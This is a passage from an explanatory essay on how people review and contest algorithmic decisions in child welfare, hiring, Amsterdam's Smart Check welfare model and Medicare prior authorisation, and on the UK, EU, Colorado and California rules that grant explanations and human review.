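If the county had simply followed the tool, the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children would have been more than twice as wide. This is partly because the simulation assumes that every child the tool rates as high risk is investigated. That is 58 per cent of all the children, more than the workers investigated. But the ratio would also have been higher, with Black children investigated 1.36 times as often as white children, compared with 1.16 times under the workers' decisions.

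The first two rows show that the gap hardly changed once the tool was in use. The workers therefore protected Black families from a disparity that the county had itself introduced, but left the old one almost unchanged. The figures also don't show which investigations were needed. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers. With the corrected data, the workers were 2 points more accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better.

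A software fault provided another test when it showed workers some miscalculated scores for a time. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. The workers had heard the caller's allegation and could look up the family's records, so they had other information to compare with the score.

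That protection is weaker when the problem is what the tool counts as risk. In 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was looking into complaints that the Allegheny tool discriminated against parents with disabilities. Critics objected that its data included records of disability benefits and mental health treatment. A worker who sees a high score can't tell how much of it comes from a mother's disability and how much from earlier reports of neglect. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes a related concern that the child welfare system already watches some families too closely and that tools like Allegheny's reflect this history.

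A randomised trial in Colorado gives firmer evidence about what such a tool changes. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) followed 4,681 children reported to one county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that the child would enter foster care within two years. The score summarised the family's past contact with social services but did not include the new allegation, which the workers could see.

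The tool did not change how many families the teams investigated, but it seems to have changed which ones. Children in the group with the tool later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, although that result fell just short of statistical significance. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved, and that result was significant.

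Teams without the tool investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, but teams with it investigated both at similar rates. The tool appears to have reduced a racial disparity in human decisions, unlike in Allegheny, where people had corrected the algorithm. However, the sample contained only 170 Black children, and dividing them by score and access to the tool left 23 in the smallest group. Grimon and Mills also estimate that teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, partly because the teams investigated fewer Hispanic and low-income families. That estimate depends on modelling because nobody tested the tool alone.

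### Recruiters with biased advice

Participants in a hiring experiment corrected very little. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for interview. Each participant saw a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to pick three people. Four of the candidates were equally well qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose that person.

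Participants had to pick three candidates, so a careful participant would choose two from one racial group and one from the other. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose mostly white and mostly minority candidates about equally often. For well-paid jobs, when the simulated AI recommended candidates from only one group, whether white or minority, participants chose mostly candidates from that group 90 per cent of the time. When the AI had a milder bias, modelled on how real language models had ranked CVs, participants' choices matched that bias almost exactly.

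The participants followed advice whether it went against racial stereotypes or fitted them, which looks more like general deference than selective adherence. Even those who called the recommendations poor shifted towards them in some conditions. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand seemed to raise the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by about 13 per cent, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

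One could defend the participants because the candidates were equally good, so using the AI to break a tie did the employer no harm, and no single choice was obviously unfair. Each participant saw only three sets of recommendations, so the bias was hard to notice. A recruiter is in much the same position, and would have to look at hundreds of decisions together to find a bias. Professional recruiters might be more careful than the participants, who were members of the public, although hiring experience made no clear difference in the experiment.

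Information probably explains the contrast with the child protection workers better than character does. Allegheny's workers had an allegation that the tool ignored, and Colorado's also had a discussion with colleagues. The participants in the hiring experiment had the same CVs the AI was supposed to have read, and less than a minute for each. A reviewer in that position has no independent reason to disagree with the AI, whoever the bias favours. The researchers conclude in a Brookings article, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, that rules requiring a human in the loop don't deal with this problem.

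### Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to remove the bias from a model before using it and measured the bias of its own staff, which cities rarely do. When someone applies for welfare there, a caseworker checks the application and may send it to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of those investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to take over the first check and send fewer people to investigators.

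Amsterdam trained a welfare fraud algorithm on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, but the first version was still more likely to wrongly flag people who were not Dutch. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures, which show why people can disagree about whether a model is fair.

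| First version of Smart Check | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| With nothing to investigate, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last, since a flag on a Dutch person was more often a mistake. This can happen because city staff had judged a larger share of the non-Dutch applications to be worth investigating. When these recorded rates differ between groups, improving one measure generally makes another worse. The rates may themselves be biased, because the city accepted that its staff's labels were open to interpretation.

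Amsterdam chose to equalise the second row, the share of each group that it would investigate for no reason. That is a sensible choice if the main worry is needless investigation. The city gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, depending on whether the applicant had a Western nationality, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants unintentionally grew.

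Caseworkers had a different bias, towards wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals. In the 2023 pilot on real applications, the adjusted model showed the same bias. It wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed attention.

Some of this may have been chance. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. If the model wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of them, and half the applicants were women, a 22 per cent difference would mean 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Staff asked for another year or so to test and refine the model. Instead, the councillor responsible ended the project in November 2023, after the city had spent roughly €500,000.

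According to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, Smart Check only gave advice, after which one employee checked the flag, another investigated and a third made the final decision. That is more human involvement than most tools get, but all three employees acted after the model had flagged someone. If it flagged more women, more women would face a home visit, however fair the employee who made the final decision was.

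Bias continued after the pilot ended, because the city went back to its caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the reporters that going back was also a decision. Amsterdam promised a report on its staff's biases and has postponed it several times. Keeping the old process may still have been right, since the model was no better and could have spread its mistakes faster, but the city had never required its staff to pass the test it applied to the software.

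### Who gets a human

In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks argues that poor people are among the first people governments sort by machine. She reasons that people who need benefits or a shelter have to hand over information that others can keep private, so agencies hold a great deal of data about them. They also have little power to refuse, and voters seldom object on their behalf, so governments can try out intrusive systems on them with little political risk. Eubanks makes a similar point about the Allegheny tool, noting that the county's records show when a family uses public services but not when it pays for a private therapist.

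Several European systems fit the argument. *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Marginalised Groups* (Jansen Reventlow, 2021) describes SyRI, a Dutch system for predicting benefit fraud that the government used mainly in low-income neighbourhoods with many immigrants, until a court ruled against it. Rotterdam dropped a fraud model that disproportionately affected migrant mothers in deprived areas (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*). In Britain, the director of Big Brother Watch told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that a Department for Work and Pensions algorithm had wrongly flagged 200,000 people for benefit reviews. An Amnesty International UK witness added that some vulnerable claimants, and people with complicated cases, cannot get what they need from the chatbots that have replaced staff.

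These examples don't prove that automated decisions reach poor people first. Banks have scored borrowers of all incomes for decades, and Jansen Reventlow also describes a Finnish man whom a credit company refused partly because he was male, lived in the countryside and spoke Finnish. There is a stronger case that poor people are more exposed, because a benefit claimant can't turn to another state the way a borrower can often turn to another lender.

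The Dutch scandal complicates the conclusion one might draw from Eubanks's argument, that marginalised people need more contact with humans. Families with low scores were paid by a machine, while those with high scores were investigated by a human. Being Dutch made it more likely that no official would ever read a family's application, which was to the family's advantage. Applicants for DWP's advances are also better off if no official reviews their claim, though a flag there normally causes a day's delay.

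So the number of people in each group who see a human would be a poor measure of whether the norm serves them. An office should also ask what the human is there to do. A caseworker who phones to find out why two payslips arrived in one month is helping, most of all when the person has irregular pay. According to Jansen Reventlow, Universal Credit's software treated some people with irregular pay as earning too much because they had received several pay cheques in the same month. If such help is available only on request, it will go mostly to people with the time and confidence to ask, which is also a problem with appeals.

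### Discretion as protection and as danger

Many supporters of the norm think marginalised groups need human judgement most. Their lives fit standard forms less well. A refugee may have no birth certificate, a cleaner may have four employers, and a disabled parent may rely on a relative whom no record mentions. A model also has fewer past cases to learn from when a group is small. An official who can listen to an explanation and act on it can correct for both problems, as Allegheny's workers sometimes did.

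Officials and employers discriminated long before they had software. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) recounts a 2004 experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent American employers CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. Those with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks. Participants in the more recent hiring experiment showed no such preference when they worked without AI. But Dutch tax staff investigated every Ghanaian applicant without using a model, and Colorado's teams seem to have investigated low-risk Black children too readily until they saw the scores.

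Both positions have good evidence, but they mostly concern different uses of discretion. Supporters cite officials who accept an explanation that clears somebody, while the critics' worst examples are of officials who decide on very little evidence that somebody needs investigating. An office could let a reviewer drop a flag for any credible reason, but require a specific recorded fact before anyone opens an investigation or adds a suspicion to a file. Sharing a suspect's nationality would not count as such a fact.

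This would have prevented the search through 6,047 Ghanaian applicants, but it would not stop officials from being more lenient with some people than others, like the bank clerks in Binns's example who forgave men's late repayments more readily than women's. If reviewers accept explanations from people who sound like themselves, group B will remain worse off even though nobody has treated its members harshly.

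An office can test for that with seeded files that are identical except for the name or nationality. If reviewers truly clear 80 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other, a test with about 80 files per group would detect the difference four times in five. To test with real cases, the office needs to know which group people belong to, which is awkward after a scandal about a tax authority that kept such records. It could store this information separately, where the people testing for bias can use it but the model and the reviewers never see it.

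### What people asked for

Amsterdam consulted the people Smart Check would affect. Its Participation Council has 15 members, including benefit recipients and their advocates, and city staff first presented the plan to them in autumn 2021. The members' objections led the city to use fewer variables and to leave out age, but in March 2022 the council still wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It added that running everyone through an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead with the pilot a year later.

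When the reporters asked Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, about discrimination in the caseworkers' existing process, she replied that the council had always said it was discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted benefits to keep up with the cost of living, less paperwork whenever someone's circumstances changed, and an end to what they felt was the city's distrust of them. These demands don't depend on whether a person or a model makes the first check, so having a human review each flag would not have met them.

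People elsewhere have been more willing to accept such tools. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites research in which families and child welfare workers thought certain proposed uses of algorithms would help considerably. The two responses are compatible, because people can welcome a tool that gets them help sooner while rejecting one used to find reasons to suspect them.

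Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. It would need much of the same data and raise some of the same privacy objections, and it might still overlook the people with the fewest records. But anyone it wrongly picked out would get a letter about a benefit they couldn't claim rather than a visit from an investigator.

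## Contesting a decision after it is made

Someone wrongly refused by an AI system may care more about getting the decision changed than about who made it first. Under the appeal version of the norm, a human reviews a case only if someone complains. This saves time for officials and for people who get what they asked for, but it doesn't help most people who are wrongly refused, because they don't appeal.

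### The refusals nobody appeals

Suppose a benefits system wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 100 of them appeal and 80 win, the other 920 wrongful refusals stand.

| Arrangement | Wrong refusals corrected | Wrong refusals that stand |
|---|---|---|
| 10% appeal and 80% of them win | 80 | 920 |
| 10% appeal and all of them win | 100 | 900 |
| 50% appeal and 80% of them win | 400 | 600 |
| Reviewers check every refusal first and correct 40% of the errors | 400 | 600 |

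Suppose 1,000 people are wrongly refused, 100 of them appeal, and 80 of those succeed. A perfect appeal panel would help only 20 more people, because the other 900 do not appeal. Reviewers who checked every refusal before it was issued would help 400 people, even if they missed the other 600. At the same success rate, appeals would help as many only if half of the wrongly refused people appealed.

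Appeal figures can mislead people about how accurate a system is. Suppose 1,000 of an office's 10,000 refusals are wrong, and appeals overturn 80 of them. A manager could infer from the 80 that about 99 per cent of refusals were right, when the true figure is 90 per cent. A critic who hears that most appeals succeed could infer that most refusals are wrong. But people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so their success rate doesn't describe everyone else. To find the real error rate, the office would have to re-examine a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

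### What a person needs in order to appeal

Suppose software rejects the cleaner's request for an advance because her tax record still shows wages from her old job. She needs to know that software was involved so that she thinks to check for a wrong record. She also needs a reason specific enough to answer, such as "our records show that you earned £1,400 last month", rather than "you did not meet our criteria". She can then dispute the figure with a letter from her former employer. She needs time to get that letter, and the office must reply before she falls behind on her rent.

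The reviewer then has to look at the case afresh. When the nurse in the subletting example complained, the complaints officer only confirmed that her score was still high. A reviewer who repeats the system's calculation with the same tax record will get the same answer.

The cleaner also needs some protection while the appeal runs. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give people a hearing before it stops their welfare payments, because someone wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while waiting. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court let the government stop disability benefits before holding a hearing. It weighed what the person stood to lose, how much an earlier hearing would reduce mistakes, and what that hearing would cost. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and the Court thought decisions based on doctors' reports were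 fairly reliable. By the same reasoning, an appeal can reasonably replace prior review when the first decision is usually right and the person can wait without serious hardship.

### Reasons and trade secrets

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the agency had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the check. A second court then asked the EU Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

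The CJEU answered in February 2025 (C-203/22). According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it would not be a concise or intelligible explanation.

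Suppose an agency tells an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of eight months. If she has lived there for nine years, she has found the mistake. If eight months is correct, she knows what counted against her but not why a recent move should make anyone a worse customer. This kind of explanation helps people challenge the facts used in a decision more than the rule applied to them.

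A company such as SCHUFA that wants to keep part of the explanation secret must now show that part to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't exempt all trade secrets from disclosure in advance.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider risk scores at sentencing even though the method behind them was secret. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, which rated him a high risk on all three of its measures. The judge referred to the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the scores because the developer wouldn't disclose how it calculated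 them.

The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the scores, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports that include the scores to carry warnings, including that the method is secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggested it might overrate the risk posed by minority offenders.

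The warnings give judges a reason to doubt a score but don't indicate how much to doubt it. A judge who reads that the tool may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders can't tell whether to discount a high score slightly or ignore it. Under the ruling, a score can't determine the sentence, but this limits the damage only if judges can keep the score from influencing them. In Virginia, risk scores clearly affected how long people spent in prison.

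### The right to a human reviewer

When an organisation makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, Article 22C of the UK GDPR gives that person four safeguards. Samiul Huq lists them as receiving information about the decision, making representations, obtaining human intervention and contesting the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, covers the safeguards in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a section it added to its draft guidance in March 2026. A human who intervenes could still do very little, so *Humans in the lead* (2026), by the London public-sector technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, calls for review that is "timely, meaningful, and competent". The safeguards also do not cover people whom an official refused because of a misleading score, if the official was meaningfully involved in the decision.

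Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision, even if a human made it. But Article 86 gives them no right to a new decision, and it will probably have little effect before the postponed rules for high-risk systems begin in December 2027.

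Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lets people ask a human to reconsider an adverse decision if AI materially influenced it. The organisation must, within 30 days of the decision, explain in plain language what the AI did. The reviewer must have training, the authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the limits of the AI's output. They must also consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output".

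However, organisations must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer whose software rejected 950 applicants could argue that reading all their applications is unreasonable, so the right may be weakest where software has replaced the most human judgement. People can correct false data about themselves but not a score or prediction. The Act gives them no new right to sue, and only the attorney general can enforce these rights. The legislature set aside $46,190 for enforcement in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

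Enforcement may also start late. LawFuel reported in June that a court had suspended enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on the AI company xAI's request to block the law. xAI will not file that request until the state finishes its rules, which were still in draft in October. In Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, and complains that the state has not estimated what the rules will cost. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. Consumer groups, including EPIC, have asked for stronger rules.

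California's privacy rules on automated decisions start on the same date. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only where software replaces human decision-making and that small businesses may not be covered. Where the rules apply, a business must generally either let people opt out or let them appeal to someone who can overturn the decision.

| Rule | Does it cover a decision a person made with AI's help? | What must the organisation explain? | Is there a right to human review? |
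|---|---|---|---|
| UK Article 22C | Not if the person was meaningfully involved | Information about the decision | Yes |
| EU GDPR | Sometimes, if the person drew strongly on a score | The procedure and principles applied | Yes, for decisions based on a contract or consent |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for high-risk systems | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
| Colorado | Yes, if AI materially influenced it | The AI's role, in plain language | Yes, if commercially reasonable |

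None of these rules expressly suspends a refusal while the person contests it. This matters a great deal in health care, which Colorado's Act largely exempts.

### Refusals of medical care

American insurers often require prior authorisation, which is the insurer's approval before a doctor treats a patient. Many people in Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled Americans, belong to private Medicare Advantage plans. The health research organisation KFF found that these plans wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and 81.7 per cent of the appeals succeeded at least in part. The invented figures of 10 and 80 per cent are close to these. About 2.9 million refusals stood, and nobody knows how many of them were wrong.

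In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, over a tool called nH Predict. The tool compares a patient with earlier ones to estimate how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to override doctors and cut off care too early. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his therapy in a nursing home after 19 days, his appeals failed, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until his death the next year. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and says it is a guide to the care a patient may need.

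The complaint also alleges that the tool has a 90 per cent error rate, because more than 90 per cent of the refusals that patients appeal are reversed. This is the critic's mistake described earlier, since the patients who appeal may have had unusually strong cases. The families' claim that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal is more worrying if true, because it would mean that 998 of every 1,000 wrongly refused patients never ask for a review. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the families pursue one for breach of contract, because the insurance documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The ruling did not settle whether the allegations are true.

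California no longer relies on appeals to correct automated refusals of medical care. Since January 2025, its Physicians Make Decisions Act has allowed only a physician or another qualified health professional to refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. Software may still approve care. Cigna's doctors would have broken such a law if, as former employees said, they signed denials without opening patients' records. But California's law doesn't cover Medicare Advantage plans or many large employers' plans, which federal law governs.

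In January 2026, Medicare began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Doctors there must get approval for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain, from private companies that use AI. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a clinician must review every refusal. The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves by not paying for treatment, but they lose their payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

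That penalty is weaker than it sounds. If 10 per cent of wrongly refused patients appeal and 80 per cent of those appeals succeed, a company keeps its payment for 92 of every 100 wrongful refusals. Medicare also cuts the companies' pay for low quality scores, but by only 5 to 10 per cent, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued for the pilot's records.

Figures from Texas suggest that reviewing every refusal still makes a difference. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that about 62 per cent of requests there are approved on the first submission, rising to 84 per cent after a physician's review. Physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that did not pass at first. If those 22 patients had needed to appeal, and had done so at the usual rates, fewer than 2 would have got their treatment. Some of the 22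 requests may only have lacked a document, so the figures don't show that the AI misjudged them all.

Elsewhere the companies failed to tell people what they had decided, and patients can't contest a refusal they don't know about. In February, Medicare officials found that the Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters, and that 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for one, some for 23 days instead of the permitted three. Doctors in Washington State complained of blank or incomplete letters. The Arizona and New Jersey companies blamed a rushed start and told officials that they had fixed most of the problems.

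Delays continued, though. In April, hospitals in Washington State reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) cites doctors and patients who called the trial "horrendous". *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) states that the records also contain reports of harm to patients. Hanson points out that the officials' letters don't establish that anyone lost care they needed.

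*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett of the pilot's first six months. Compared with other states, use of the steroid injections fell by about 15 per cent and use of the other targeted services by about 20 per cent, while use of untargeted services did not change significantly. This is good if the missing treatments were wasteful, as Medicare believes most of them are, but the totals don't distinguish a useless injection from one that would have let somebody walk. Part of the fall may also come from doctors who have stopped asking for approval. Their patients have no refusal to appeal, and no clinician reviews their cases.

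### The cost of checking every refusal

Checking every refusal before it is issued takes a lot of staff time. In the earlier example, the system issues 10,000 refusals, 1,000 of them wrong. If reviewers spend 20 minutes on each refusal and catch 40 per cent of the errors, they correct 400 errors in about 3,300 hours. If the office relies on appeals instead, and 100 wrongly refused people appeal along with 450 rightly refused people, the appeals take 1,100 hours at two hours each and correct 80 errors.

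Handling appeals takes a third as many hours in total as reviewing every refusal, but more for each error corrected, nearly 14 hours instead of about 8. Appeals would take less time per correction if hardly anyone with a weak case appealed. If the same system also grants 90,000 requests, checking those would take another 30,000 hours and delay people who are content with the result. The time required is therefore a strong argument against reviewing every decision, but a weaker one against reviewing every refusal, at least where a refusal does serious harm.

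Even an office that reviews every refusal should keep the appeal, because the cleaner may be the only person who knows that her tax record is wrong. This supports the American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, who argued in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that people should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to rules for the systems themselves. They base this right on the American tradition of due process and would extend it to private companies. They also compare laws that set exact steps with those that set only a general standard, and laws that guarantee just a procedure with those that also give a right to a particular outcome.

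Colorado chose a procedure with a loose standard, while American law on credit card bills sets exact steps. A cardholder who disputes a charge in writing within 60 days can withhold that amount while the card company investigates, and the company must finish within 90 days. These steps let the cardholder get through the dispute without a lawyer or savings. Similarly, a law could require an insurer to keep paying for a patient's therapy while an appeal is pending. The drawback is that some patients would receive care they weren't entitled to, but the insurer would also have a reason to decide quickly.

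One successful appeal does not help other people with the same problem. Robodebt officials, for example, reworked only the debts that tribunals had rejected. An office could search for similar cases after each successful appeal. If the 80 people who won had been refused because of a fault that also affected 300 people who never appealed, the office could correct all 380 refusals.

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that work on human oversight concentrates on the judge or caseworker and neglects the person they decide about, who needs "room to understand, question, and reshape" the decision. Ji also objects that ways of reversing a decision tend to start after someone else has set the goal. The advocates in Amsterdam who asked for less paperwork and less suspicion had a similar complaint. Ji wants institutions to record the assumptions behind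 their recommendations, give people second chances, and help them return to options that a bad recommendation closed off.

Ji writes mainly about choices that shape a life, such as a career, and these demands would be excessive for most refusals. If DWP wrongly refuses the cleaner a £300 advance and pays her the next day, there is little harm left to repair. The demands fit better where delay reduces what a person can recover. A patient who wins an appeal a year after leaving a nursing home can get the money back, but by then the therapy may no longer help them walk.
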